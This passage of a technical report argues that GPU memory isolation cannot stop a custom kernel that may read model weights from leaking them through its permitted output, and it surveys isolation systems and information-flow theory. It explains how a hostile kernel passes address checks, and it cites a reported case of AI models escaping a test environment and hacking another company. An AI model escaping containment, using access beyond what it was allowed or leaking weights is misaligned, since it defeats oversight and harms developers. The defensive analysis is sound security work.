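# Why memory isolation cannot stop a GPU kernel from leaking the model weights it is given

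## What a kernel does with model weights, and the argument in outline

A kernel is a small program that runs on an accelerator, the kind of processor that does most of the arithmetic in machine learning. The usual accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). An operating system's kernel is a different thing. Training or running a large AI model means launching a great many kernels. One multiplies two tables of numbers, the next rescales the result, and so on. Some of them must read the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.

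Developers want to keep those weights secret while running kernels they do not fully trust. Memory isolation, meaning any mechanism that limits which addresses a program may read or write, cannot stop such a kernel from leaking the weights. A kernel that is allowed to read the weights is also allowed to write an output, and memory isolation does not limit which numbers it writes there.

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the model without paying to train it, and pays only to run it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average about three quarters of a word). The thief also needs the model's architecture, its structure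 before training, but may be able to infer that from the weights. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) points out that a stolen model runs without the safeguards that its developer applies to the commercial version.

Distillation can copy much of a model's ability without taking its weights, by training a new model on the old one's answers. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), American agencies accuse six China-based firms of doing this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Distillation needs no access to kernels and yields an imitation, whereas a leak through a kernel would yield the weights themselves.

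### One multiplication, step by step

A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of dimensions; a matrix is a tensor with two. Models store their weights as tensors, and the most common thing to do with a weight tensor is to multiply something by it. Take the operation Y = XW. X holds 4,096 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers. These numbers are activations, the intermediate values that a model computes from its input and its weights. W is a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192. The number in row i and column j of the result is

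Y[i, j] = X[i, 1]·W[1, j] + X[i, 2]·W[2, j] + … + X[i, 8192]·W[8192, j].

All the numbers are in bfloat16, a format that takes 2 bytes and trades precision for range. The sizes follow (1 MiB is 1,048,576 bytes):

| Tensor | Role | Shape | Count of numbers | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | activations, input | 4,096 × 8,192 | 33,554,432 | 64 MiB |
| W | weights, input | 8,192 × 8,192 | 67,108,864 | 128 MiB |
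| Y | activations, output | 4,096 × 8,192 | 33,554,432 | 64 MiB |

W is a small part of a large model. According to RAND, the weights of frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes. One terabyte would hold about 7,450 matrices the size of W.

W is already in the accelerator's main memory before the multiplication starts. *CloakLM* (2026), which proposes a way to disguise how weights are laid out in memory, reports that machine-learning frameworks place them in large, contiguous regions, where they stay for as long as the model is in service, and that kernels read them repeatedly in a predictable order. An ordinary program on the host computer then launches the kernel and passes it the addresses and shapes of X and W, and the address of an empty region for Y. A tensor passed to a kernel as an input in this way is called an operand.

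The accelerator runs the kernel's code in many groups of threads at once, and each group computes one rectangular tile of Y. With a typical tile size of 128 by 128, Y has 2,048 tiles. To compute a tile, a group loads 128 full rows of X (2 MiB) and 128 full columns of W (another 2 MiB), piece by piece, into the small, fast memory on the chip. It multiplies them, adds up the products, rounds the sums to bfloat16 and writes the 32 KiB result to its part of Y.

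All of this is routine, but by the time the code writes 32 KiB of numbers to memory, it has processed 2 MiB of W in readable form. Only the kernel's own instructions ensure that those numbers are the product of X and W. The whole of Y has exactly half as many bytes as W.

### How research code reaches the accelerator

Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They write Python in a framework such as PyTorch or JAX, which can represent their program as a graph of standard operations, with tensors passing from one to the next. A compiler turns the graph into kernels, either by generating code for them or by calling ready-made ones from a library, and it often fuses several operations into one kernel to read and write memory less often. The researcher chooses the operations and their order, but the people who wrote the compiler and the library determine the instructions that carry them out.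 A defender who trusts those people therefore knows that the kernel for Y = XW multiplies matrices.

Custom kernels remove that assurance. A custom kernel is one that the user writes, usually because the compiler's version is too slow or does not exist yet. Three common languages for writing them are CUDA, Nvidia's extension of C++; Pallas, which is part of JAX and serves both GPUs and TPUs; and Triton, which Red Hat's *Protecting Triton kernel deployments with cryptographic signatures* (2026) describes as a language and compiler with Python-like syntax and fine-grained control over memory and parallelism. The custom kernel enters the graph as a single opaque node. The compiler has the shapes and number formats of the operands and the output, but it does not analyse the computation inside the kernel. The kernel's author may therefore label the node "matrix multiplication" even if the code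 does something else.

Triton's just-in-time compiler produces the GPU code when the program runs and caches it for the next run. Someone who has reviewed the Python-like source has therefore not seen the code that the GPU will execute, which matters for any scheme of approving and signing kernels.

### Who might have written the kernel

The simplest hostile kernel author is a person who means to steal the weights, perhaps an employee. RAND lists 38 ways attackers could go after weights, including bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A kernel engineer at an AI laboratory would be a sensible target for bribery.

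An honest author can also deliver a hostile kernel if someone has tampered with a library, compiler or cached file that the work depends on. *CloakLM* cites the backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression package, as a case where one compromised component opened a way into otherwise isolated machines. *Crypto Miner Attack* (2025) looks at hostile code in a model's custom layers, which defenders often overlook because GPU workloads are hard to monitor. The attackers wanted free computation for mining cryptocurrency. The paper is evidence that hostile code can hide in these layers, but not that anyone has used such code to take weights.

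An AI agent may also have written the kernel. In July 2026, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's systems had broken out of a testing environment and hacked into another AI company (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). That incident did not involve kernels, but it makes it hard to justify trusting code merely because the developer's own model wrote it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a preliminary draft, treats misaligned or compromised models as a distinct form of insider threat but leaves measures specific to that threat to later versions (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026).

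RAND defines five security levels by the attackers that a system at each level can probably stop. SL1 is enough against amateurs. SL2 stops most professional but opportunistic attacks, and SL3 stops criminal syndicates and insiders such as disgruntled employees. SL4 is for standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies, and the most capable states can run more than a hundred of these operations a year. SL5 is for the handful of operations that those states prioritize most. Thiergart and colleagues describe the SL5 attacker as roughly 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years with up to $1 billion.

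The defender in this report aims for SL5, which is well beyond present practice. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. In December 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. According to ProtoThema, Anthropic replied that defence against advanced state-backed threats needed more investment, and OpenAI replied that it used multiple layers of protection.

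Custom kernels are hard to reconcile even with SL3, though. Under RAND's benchmark for that level, any code with access to the weights should offer only simple forms of access and use as little outside code as possible, all of it highly trusted and well established. A kernel that a researcher, or a researcher's AI agent, has just written meets none of these conditions.

### The four premises

The argument that memory isolation cannot protect weights from such a kernel has four premises:

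1. Some kernels must read weights in a usable form.
2. Those kernels must write an output.
3. Memory isolation restricts the addresses that a kernel uses, and places no restriction on the values that it writes there.
4. Someone whom the attacker controls can read the output, or something computed from it.

If all four premises hold, a hostile kernel can pass information about the weights to the attacker without any forbidden memory access, so memory isolation alone does not keep the weights secret. This shows that a leak is possible, but not how much would leak per call, how long leaking a whole model would take, or whether some other measure would catch or prevent the leak. Later sections test each premise. The argument fails if a defender can make any one of them false.

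The first premise holds because XW cannot be computed without W. RAND observes that most uses of a model do not require flexible read access to the full weights, so an organisation can have its staff use the model through an interface that resists copying. That is a good reason to restrict people's access to the weights, but some kernel behind the interface must still multiply by W. Not every kernel needs the weights, however. Many handle only activations, and a defender might let only trusted kernels access the weights, or hope to compute on encrypted weights.

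The second premise is hard to deny, because a kernel without an output is useless. A defender can restrict the output by fixing its shape or by comparing its values with those from a reference implementation, a trusted and usually slower program for the same computation. The kernel's running time can also depend on the weights, and no test of the output's values covers it.

The third premise is the main technical one. Memory isolation typically relies on bounds checks, which test whether each memory access falls inside an allowed region. In the running example, the kernel may read X and W and write to Y. A hostile kernel can stay within these regions, because its task already requires it to read W and write to Y, so every access passes the check. To prevent the leak, the defender would have to control the content of Y, which the check does not examine.

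The fourth premise varies most from case to case. Y feeds the next layer of the model, and after many layers a short piece of text may be all that leaves the data centre. An insider who studies activations can read Y directly. A customer on the internet sees only the text, which is computed from Y but gives a far narrower view. Logs, saved intermediate results and speed measurements fall between these two. A defender who tightly controls what leaves the protected area could make the premise false for most attackers, or let information out too slowly to be useful to them.

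The same argument applies to the vendor's own multiplication kernel, which also reads W and writes Y. Memory isolation does not protect the weights from that kernel either, so the defender has to trust the people who wrote it. That makes the kernel part of the trusted code base, which is all the code that must be free of malice and serious error for the weights to stay secret. Custom kernels raise the problem in practice because developers keep adding them to that code base, often in a hurry.

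### The public record

The argument is based on how kernels work. As of late 2026, no theft of model weights through a kernel's permitted output is publicly known. Searches of the web, research preprints and the news found only related cases.

The closest hardware attack is *GPUBreach* (2026), which uses Rowhammer, a technique that disturbs memory cells by rapidly accessing their neighbours. The attack can read any part of a GPU's memory, and the paper demonstrates it on a model that another user was running on the same GPU. The weights obtained were enough to tell reliably which of four families of open models, each with about 7 billion parameters, the victim's model came from. Memory isolation failed here, so better isolation would be the right response. Unit 42's *ModeLeak* describes a poisoned model that, once a team had deployed it on Google's Vertex AI platform, could gain privileges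 it should not have had and copy out the team's other models. In the leaks of frontier models that RAND counts, one certain (Meta's) and one arguable (Mistral's), people who had received the files simply passed them on.

The absence of a known case is only weak evidence against the argument. Many of the national security experts whom RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they knew of had never become public. An attacker who can copy a file or read a GPU's whole memory also has no reason to use a kernel's output. The kernel route would probably become attractive only once a defender had closed the easier ones, and according to RAND, no developer had done that in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues, who are planning for a developer that does, list a closely related problem among the gaps in today's accelerators. They call it a composition attack, in which a sequence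 of individually authorised operations together leak the secret.

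## What memory isolation proves about a GPU kernel

The argument's third premise is that memory isolation restricts which addresses a kernel uses, not which values it writes. Whether that is true depends on what real isolation systems check, when they check it, and what passing the check proves.

Ordinary GPUs already provide some isolation. Pavlidakis, Vasiliadis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Guardian* that each CUDA program gets its own context, the GPU's counterpart of a process, and cannot access another context's memory. Protection within a context is much coarser. In *Securing GPU via Region-based Bounds Checking*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022) placed two 64-byte buffers next to each other on an Nvidia GPU and had a kernel write past the end of one. A write within the same 512 bytes had no effect. A write slightly further on overwrote the other buffer, and only a write beyond a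 2 MB boundary made the GPU abort the kernel. The researchers infer that the GPU protects memory in 2 MB units.

Lee and colleagues cite an attack called Mind Control, which exploited an error of this kind, a buffer overflow in a GPU kernel, to run the attacker's own code and make a neural network less accurate. The systems below are designed to prevent such attacks or to keep one customer's program out of another's memory.

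### Confining each program to its own memory

Guardian lets several customers' programs run on one GPU at the same time. The programs have to share a context, which removes the ordinary separation between them. Guardian restores that separation in software by giving each program one contiguous partition of GPU memory and rewriting its kernels so that they cannot access memory outside it.

Guardian rewrites the kernels before the program runs. Nvidia's compiler turns CUDA code into PTX, an intermediate code that the driver can translate for any Nvidia GPU, and even Nvidia's closed libraries contain it. Guardian adds two instructions before every load (a read from memory) and every store (a write to memory). These keep the low-order bits of the address and replace the high-order bits with those of the program's own partition, so an address outside the partition becomes one inside it. Nothing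 reports the error, but the kernel cannot reach anyone else's data. PyTorch alone contains 27,987 kernels with about 2.9 million loads and stores, and Guardian found and protected all of them.

Guardian gives only one trusted process access to the GPU. That process launches the rewritten kernels and checks every copy between the host and the GPU. Because Guardian treats all kernels as unsafe, its guarantee also covers a kernel written by an attacker.

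However, the guarantee applies only to whole programs. Pavlidakis and colleagues state that Guardian neither prevents nor detects illegal accesses within a single program, because it keeps no record of individual buffers. If one program serves the model, X, Y, W and every other weight matrix on that GPU lie in the same partition. A kernel that the program launches to multiply by W can read and overwrite all of them.

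### Checking the bounds of each buffer

GPUShield, which Lee and colleagues propose in the 2022 paper, checks accesses to individual buffers. When a program launches a kernel, the GPU driver fills in a table with the start, size and read-only status of each buffer the program passes. The driver also gives each buffer a random identifier, encrypts it, and stores it in the unused upper bits of the buffer's pointer. At each access, new hardware uses the identifier to look up the buffer's bounds and compares them with the lowest and highest addresses that a group of threads has requested. If an address is out of bounds, the hardware either raises a fault or records the error, returning zero for a load and discarding a store. The compiler removes checks that it can prove unnecessary.

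GPUShield can therefore enforce almost exactly the rule in the running example, that the kernel may read X and W and write only to Y. The table also holds separate bounds for each of the kernel's local variables, but it has only one entry for the whole heap, from which kernels can request memory while running.

*Let-Me-In*, by Lee, Chung and colleagues (2025), doesn't use the table. It makes each buffer's size a power of two and starts the buffer at a multiple of that size. The hardware can then work out where a buffer begins and ends from an address and the size, which fits in the pointer. X and Y are 2²⁶ bytes each and W is 2²⁷, so they would need no padding. The hardware checks a pointer when the kernel does arithmetic on it, rather than when the kernel uses it. The design also protects individual buffers in the heap and in fast on-chip memory, where a multiplication kernel keeps its pieces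 of X and W.

Ibn Ziad, Damani and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) point out in *GPUArmor* that GPUShield can protect at most 128 buffers on machines with 57-bit addresses, because it runs out of spare pointer bits. GPUArmor instead looks up bounds in a structure that can hold bounds for any number of buffers. The compiler finds the pointers from which a kernel derives all its others and inserts a new instruction to fetch their bounds at the start. A second new instruction checks each derived pointer before the kernel uses it, and a small cache holds recently used bounds. GPUArmor also catches many uses of a buffer after the program has freed it.

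All three designs need new hardware, but CuSafe, which Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) presented at the USENIX Security conference, runs on existing Nvidia GPUs. It is a sanitizer, a tool that finds memory errors while a program is running. CuSafe uses a tag in the pointer and bounds stored in the buffer to look for accesses outside a buffer, uses of freed memory and attempts to free the same memory twice. Lu and colleagues tested how well it detects errors on 33 programs and report that it has the best coverage of any GPU sanitizer.

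Per-buffer checks cannot separate tensors within the same buffer. If a framework packs several weight tensors into one allocation, the bounds enclose all of them.

The guarantees also depend on who wrote the kernel. GPUShield and Let-Me-In both assume an honest kernel with a bug that the attacker exploits through malicious input. Let-Me-In assumes that the attacker cannot alter the program's machine code, because anyone who could would already have the privileges that such attacks are meant to gain. A hostile kernel author breaks this assumption. Let-Me-In relies on the compiler to mark the instructions that the hardware must check, and GPUArmor relies on it to insert the checks. Neither guarantee means much if the attacker supplies finished machine code. To prevent this, a defender could accept custom kernels only as source code and compile them with a trusted compiler.

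### Validating a kernel before it runs

Honeycomb avoids having to trust the compiler. As Mai, Zhao and colleagues (2023) describe it in *Honeycomb*, a program called a validator analyses a kernel's machine code when an application loads it, and accepts the kernel only if it can show that three conditions hold:

- The kernel never reads a register that it has not first set.
- Every memory access stays within the regions where the kernel may make it.
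- The kernel jumps only to valid entry points in its own code.

Their example for the second condition is a kernel that fills an array with a number b. Each thread writes b to the address

base + 4·t, where t = 256·(block number) + (thread number).

The block number is below 128 and the thread number below 256, so t is at most 32,767 and the highest address is base + 131,068. The validator then requires only that base be far enough below the top of the permitted region. A trusted monitor checks this precondition against the actual arguments each time the application launches the kernel. The preconditions restrict the array's address and the number of threads, but not b.

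The analysis is sound, which means that any access the validator proves safe is safe in every possible run. The validator cannot prove some accesses safe, such as when a kernel uses a number it read from memory as an array index. The developer must then add a check that the kernel performs at runtime.

Because the validator reads machine code, its guarantee holds even if the kernel's author is hostile or the compiler has been tampered with. It would also catch illegal accesses in code that a just-in-time compiler produced after a human reviewed the source. Like Guardian, though, Honeycomb sets its boundaries between applications. It divides each application's addresses into four regions with different access rules and gives the application's kernels full access to the private region. For a matrix multiplication, the preconditions mostly ensure that the matrices lie in that region, so X, W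 and Y would all be there.

### What the checks cost

The published tests suggest that strict isolation slows models down only modestly. If it slowed them down too much, developers might do without it, and what it proves would hardly matter.

| System | Reported by | Test | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guardian | Pavlidakis and colleagues | Two Nvidia GPUs; neural networks in Caffe and PyTorch that launch up to billions of kernels | 4–12%, average 9% |
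| GPUShield | Lee and colleagues | Simulated Nvidia and Intel GPUs; 88 CUDA and 17 OpenCL benchmarks | 0.8% on average for the Rodinia benchmarks |
| Let-Me-In | Lee and colleagues | Proposed GPU hardware | 0.2% |
| GPUArmor | Ibn Ziad and colleagues | Simulation of 28 CUDA kernels from science, 5G decoding and graphics | 8% on average; 2.2% for a variant that needs no recompilation |
| CuSafe | Lu and colleagues | 44 programs, including the language models LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA3-8B | 13% on average, with 0.3% more memory |
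| Honeycomb | Mai and colleagues | One AMD GPU; 23 applications | From 11% faster to 27% slower |

Guardian is fast partly because it does not detect violations. Its two added instructions take about 8 clock cycles, whereas fetching data from the GPU's main memory takes 220 to 350. When Pavlidakis and colleagues instead had the kernel test each address and stop on a violation, programs took 1.7 times as long as without protection.

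Honeycomb's overhead was especially low on language models. Mai and colleagues report about 2% for BERT and NanoGPT, with detailed results of 2% and 0% respectively. These models spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and multiplication kernels access memory so regularly that the validator could prove them safe without adding run-time checks. The validator analysed all of NanoGPT's kernels once, at loading, in 162 milliseconds. The prototype ran without AMD's hardware protection for the virtual machine that controls the GPU, so a complete system might be slower.

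The models in these tests were small. BERT had 110 million parameters, and the NanoGPT model had 124 million. None of GPUArmor's 28 kernels came from a language model. The best evidence on a larger model is from the project page of *CuSafe*, which reports an overhead below 15% on LLaMA 3 8B. Even so, a developer who wanted per-buffer bounds checks could probably tolerate the overhead, particularly with hardware support, but the checks would not stop the leak through Y.

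### What confidential computing adds

The host computer's operating system can normally read the memory of every program running on it, and so can the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines. An administrator, or an attacker with an administrator's privileges, could therefore copy the weights without using a GPU kernel. Confidential computing is designed to prevent this. The processor creates a trusted execution environment, a protected area where a program can work on unencrypted data that the host cannot read.

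AMD's version, SEV-SNP, encrypts data before it leaves the processor for the main memory and tracks which virtual machine owns each page. Extending the protection to a GPU also requires encrypting the traffic between the two processors. Honeycomb leaves data unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, which is usually in the same package as the processor in modern GPUs, and Mai and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot observe it there. Encrypting the traffic cut the peak speed of copying between host and GPU from 10.63 to 2.20 gigabytes per second. This slowdown is tolerable for weights, since they stay on the GPU once loaded. Nvidia's H100 has its own trusted execution environment.

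Confidential computing also provides attestation, a signed statement of which code is running. The hardware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software that has started and adds a signature that outsiders cannot forge. The owner of the weights releases the decryption key only after checking the signature and confirming that the fingerprint matches the expected one, which it won't if someone has tampered with the software. In Honeycomb, the attested software includes the monitor that launches only validated kernels, so the owner can confirm remotely that the address checks are in place.

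Neither the encryption nor the attestation involves any judgement about what a kernel does with data it may read. The environment exists so that the code inside can work on readable data, and the kernel is part of that code. By the time it multiplies by W, the encryption has done its job and W is in plain form. Attestation identifies code without assessing it. If a developer has approved a hostile kernel by mistake, the fingerprint will match and the statement will be true. (Researchers have also proposed attesting the sequence of tasks that a GPU runs, which bears on keeping custom kernels away from weights.)

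Confidential computing does not replace bounds checks either. Ibn Ziad and colleagues note that attackers can exploit memory errors even inside a trusted execution environment. The two protect against different attackers, so a developer defending valuable weights would want both.

### What isolation does achieve

Per-buffer checks stop a kernel from reading any tensor it was not passed, so a kernel can typically read at most one of a large model's many weight matrices per call. This severely limits a hostile kernel that handles only activations, because it never receives any weights. It limits a hostile multiplication kernel much less, because programs use the same kernel for many layers. Over one pass through the model, that kernel may receive a large share of the weight matrices in turn, each time with permission.

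Isolation also keeps a kernel from writing into another program's buffers. Without it, a hostile kernel could copy weights to memory that a less protected program was about to send over the network.

The third benefit is that a kernel cannot corrupt the runtime, the software that loads and launches kernels. Honeycomb keeps a kernel's code and arguments where the kernel cannot modify them, so the kernel cannot pass validation and then rewrite itself. GPUShield would stop Mind Control at its first step, the overflow. Isolation can also expose faults in the surrounding software. While building the part of Honeycomb that supervises AMD's driver, Mai and colleagues found five security bugs in the driver, including an out-of-bounds access. AMD's developers confirmed and fixed all five.

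If isolation lets a kernel write only to Y, a defender of the weights knows where to inspect what it wrote. Comparing Y with a trusted result would be useless if the kernel could leave a second copy elsewhere or alter the program making the comparison. Most of the other remedies therefore require isolation, although isolation alone is not sufficient.

### Why every check passes

In the running example, the kernel loads only from X and W and stores only to Y, and the rules allow all of these accesses.

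A load involves an address. A store involves an address and a value. An address check accepts a run of the kernel if

every loaded address lies in a readable region, and every stored address lies in a writable region.

Memory isolation restricts which addresses a kernel can access, but not the values it writes to them. Two kernels can load from the same addresses and write to the same positions in Y, in the same order, while one writes the product XW and the other writes different numbers that also depend on W. A system that checks only addresses must accept both or reject both. Rejecting the correct kernel would stop the model from working, so the system accepts the malicious one too.

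Guardian's sample code shows this for a single store instruction, which has the address in one register and the value in another. Guardian adds two instructions that change the address register but not the value register.

Honeycomb's validator also reconstructs how data moves through the kernel, but it does so to work out addresses. In the array-filling example, it proves that b goes to the right place, and the proof holds for every value of b. A value affects the proof only if the kernel later uses it to compute an address, as with the array index read from memory.

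### A limit of scope

These limits are not defects in the six systems, which were designed for other purposes. Guardian separates customers who share a GPU. GPUShield, Let-Me-In, GPUArmor and CuSafe deal with memory errors, chiefly accesses outside a buffer. Honeycomb protects applications from one another and from an untrusted host. GPUShield and Let-Me-In explicitly exclude covert channels, which send information through something not meant to carry it, such as running time. Guardian and Honeycomb explicitly exclude side channels, which leak information unintentionally through similar effects. *ShadowScope* (2025), which proposes monitoring kernels as they run, describes existing GPU defences in general as addressing only a subset of attacks.

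These systems were built for settings where the leak through Y is not an attack. A cloud customer who runs a kernel on their own data may put anything in the output, including a complete copy of the input. The leak is a problem only when the person who wrote the kernel, or who will read its output, has no right to the data it must process, as when a developer keeps weights secret from its own researchers.

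An isolation system could in principle check the values in Y as well as their addresses, but it would need a rule for which values are acceptable. The obvious rule, that Y must reveal nothing about W, would also reject a correct kernel, because the correct Y depends on W.

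## Secrecy when the correct answer depends on the secret

A workable rule for Y has to let the correct product through and stop anything else about W. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general problem. A customer who has already prevented all unauthorised access gives confidential data to a service, which is a program that belongs to someone else. The service can still do harm by performing its task badly or by passing the data to its owner. Bad work shows up as wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no trace. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem. For model weights, the customer is the developer, the service is the kernel, and the service's owner is whoever wrote the kernel.

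### Lampson's bill

Lampson lists the ways he could think of for a service to leak data. It might keep the data until the service's owner next calls it, write the data to a file or send it in a message. Memory isolation largely blocks the equivalent routes for a kernel. The service might also leak through a covert channel, by varying how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can detect the change in speed.

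The closest match to Y on Lampson's list is the bill. The service's owner must receive a copy, and the amount charged could carry information about the customer's data. Restricting the form of the bill reduces the leak to a few bits or tens of bits. To eliminate it, Lampson proposes masking, in which the customer determines the bill's contents. He admits that this sounds absurd, but purchase orders work the same way, since the vendor publishes its prices, the customer calculates the bill from them, and the vendor may refuse the job.

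Y resembles the bill in that the kernel has to deliver it and the attacker may be able to read it. To mask Y, the developer, rather than the kernel's author, would have to determine every number in it by making sure that the output follows the known rule, Y = XW. For covert channels, Lampson also mentions the less demanding option of tolerating some leakage and limiting how much they can carry.

### Access control and information flow

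Memory isolation is a form of access control. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) defines access control as restricting the operations that someone may perform on an object. An information-flow policy restricts what someone can infer about the object by observing how the system behaves. A person who reads Y may infer a great deal about W without having access to it.

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines noninterference, the classic information-flow policy, for systems with several users. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. This means that deleting the first group's commands from any sequence of commands must leave the second group's outputs unchanged.

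The version for a single program changes a secret input instead of deleting commands. A kernel K satisfies noninterference if, for every X and every pair of weight matrices W₁ and W₂,

K(X, W₁) = K(X, W₂).

Someone who sees only the output of such a kernel learns nothing about the weights from it.

Correct matrix multiplication fails this test. Let X be the row (1, 1) and let W be a column of two numbers, so that XW is their sum. The weights (2, 3) give 5 and the weights (2, 4) give 6, so the correct output changes when the secret does. A kernel could pass only if its output did not depend on W, which would make it useless for running a model.

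### Declaring what the kernel may release

Sabelfeld and Myers (2003), in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, deal with programs that must reveal something about a secret in order to work. A password checker reveals whether a guess was right, and a payroll program may publish the average salary. Their policy, delimited release, starts from a declaration of the expression whose value the program may release. If two secrets give that expression the same value, the observer must see the same thing in both cases. If the values differ, the policy allows the outputs to differ in any way. For matrix multiplication the declared expression is XW, and the condition on the kernel becomes

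if XW₁ = XW₂, then K(X, W₁) = K(X, W₂).

Sabelfeld and Myers illustrate the policy with two employees who earn 2 and 3. Their average salary is 2.5, even if they swap salaries. A dishonest program first overwrites every salary with the first employee's and then takes the average. It prints 2 before the swap and 3 after it, so it violates the policy. They call this a laundering attack. The program does perform the approved averaging step, but on data it has already altered. A reviewer who confirms that a kernel multiplies two matrices has therefore not shown that it multiplies the right ones.

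Four kernels illustrate what the policy allows and what it forbids. If X is again (1, 1), the weights (2, 3) and (3, 2) both give a product of 5.

| What the kernel returns | Output for (2, 3) | Output for (3, 2) | Delimited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| XW | 5 | 5 | Passes |
| 2XW | 10 | 10 | Passes |
| Part of W (its first number) | 2 | 3 | Fails |
| XW with its last digits altered according to W | 5.01 | 5.02 | Fails |

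A kernel must satisfy the condition for every pair of weights and every X, so one bad pair is enough to fail it. The kernels that return XW and 2XW meet this requirement because W affects their output only through XW. More generally, a kernel satisfies delimited release exactly when someone who knew X and XW, but not W, could work out its output.

Functional correctness is therefore enough to keep the output values from revealing anything beyond the declared result, because a correct kernel always returns that result. Secrecy does not require correctness, however. The kernel that returns 2XW gives the wrong answer but leaks nothing extra, and a kernel that returns only zeros satisfies even noninterference. A defender who requires correctness will reject these harmless kernels, but loses little because they are useless.

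For this to work, the declared result must fix the order of the additions and the rounding. Computers round as they add, and the rounding errors depend on the individual terms and their order, so two weight matrices with the same exact product can give slightly different results even in an honest kernel. If the declaration allows many correct answers, a kernel could choose among them according to W. The policy also covers only values. Sabelfeld and Myers compare the final results of runs that finish, so a kernel that always returns the correct product could still leak through its running time.

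Delimited release also does not limit what the declared result itself reveals. In the running example, W has 2³⁰ bits and Y has 2²⁹, so a single product cannot determine W. On average, at least 2 to the power 2²⁹ different weight matrices share each possible output. Several products together reveal more, because each row of X yields one linear equation for each column of W. A column contains 8,192 unknown numbers, so someone who could choose the rows and read the exact products would have enough equations to solve for W after two calls to a correct kernel. Goguen and Meseguer set aside this kind of problem, in which people infer forbidden information from information they are allowed to have. Testing the kernel cannot solve it, so the developer has to control who chooses X and who sees Y.

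### Two kernels, one list of addresses

A kernel that returns XW and one that returns XW with its last digits altered can use the same addresses in the same order and at the same times. Delimited release accepts the first and rejects the second, but a monitor that has access only to addresses cannot tell them apart, whatever its rules.

Even if a monitor also recorded the values, a single run would not show whether information had leaked. Schneider studied monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. His analysis covers monitors of individual memory accesses, and he notes that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as Guardian does with addresses, makes no material difference. All such monitors check each run separately, and Schneider proved that they can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite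 point in a run. Access control is a safety property because a store outside Y breaks the rule as soon as the kernel attempts it.

The absence of information flow is not a safety property, because a single run cannot show that it was violated. Suppose a kernel outputs 5. Whether the 5 reveals anything beyond XW depends on what the kernel would have output for other weights with the same product, and the record of this run does not contain those outputs.

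Clarkson and Schneider (2009) developed a theory of such policies in *Hyperproperties*. An ordinary property divides individual runs into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A hyperproperty divides sets of runs in the same way, so it can express how runs must relate to one another. A limit on average response time over all runs is an example, since one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough. Every information-flow policy that Clarkson and Schneider examined was a hyperproperty and not a property of single runs. They do not claim that this holds for every such policy, because researchers have no agreed definition of information flow.

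Two runs with the same X and the same XW but different outputs are enough to reveal a violation of delimited release. Clarkson and Schneider describe a way to prove that no such pair exists. The verifier joins two copies of the program and proves that if they start with matching public inputs, they always finish with matching public outputs. For delimited release, the proof also assumes that the declared results match at the start. Testing the kernel on pairs of weights is much weaker, because a hostile kernel could behave correctly on every pair the tester tries.

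Under Schneider's result, a monitor can prevent the leak only by enforcing a stricter rule that also rules it out. One of his examples forbids a program from sending messages once it has read a file. The equivalent for a kernel would be a ban on storing anything after loading from W. A monitor could enforce this from addresses alone, and nothing about W would reach Y, but the kernel could not write the product to Y either. A more useful stricter rule is that Y must be correct. A monitor can check from a single run whether the numbers in Y equal the declared result, if necessary by redoing the multiplication, but it needs the values of X, W and Y as well as the addresses.

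### What static analysis can settle

Schneider's result does not apply to tools that analyse a program's code before it runs, because they can cover all its possible runs at once. Programmers have had tools for static information-flow analysis for decades, so one might object that a developer could run one on each custom kernel and accept those that pass.

A typical tool of this kind labels each variable as secret or public. It rejects any program that assigns a secret value to a public variable or uses a secret to decide which public variable to change. A kernel's author cannot fool it by making the kernel behave well during tests. But if the developer labels W secret and Y public, the tool will reject the correct kernel because Y depends on W, which the developer already knew. It will reject all four kernels in the table for the same reason, since its labels record only whether a value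 depends on W, not how.

Sabelfeld and Myers's type system for delimited release is more discriminating. It lets the program release a declared expression if the program has not already changed any of the variables in it. This catches the laundering attack on the salaries. The developer would have to write the declaration, because a hostile author could declare W.

The type system also rejects harmless programs, which is a more serious difficulty. Sabelfeld and Myers give the example of a program that replaces a secret number with its parity (whether it is odd or even) and then releases the parity. Multiplication kernels follow the same pattern. They keep a running total for each number in Y, update it thousands of times as they add products, and release it at the end. To accept such a kernel, the tool would have to prove that the final total equals the declared sum. That amounts to proving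 the kernel correct, which is a job for tools that prove two programs equivalent.

Static analysis could still confirm the narrower property that a kernel never uses a weight to choose an address or to decide which instructions to run next. Ordinary matrix multiplication does not need to do either, and ruling both out would remove two ways for W to affect the running time.

### Counting the bits that leak

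Noninterference and delimited release give only a yes or a no. If a defender cannot rule out a leak and can only limit it, the useful measure comes from quantitative information flow, which counts the bits that a program reveals. Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, starts from the idea that an attacker's initial uncertainty about a secret equals the information leaked plus the uncertainty that remains. If the program is deterministic and all values of the secret are equally likely, he shows that

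bits leaked = log₂(number of possible outputs).

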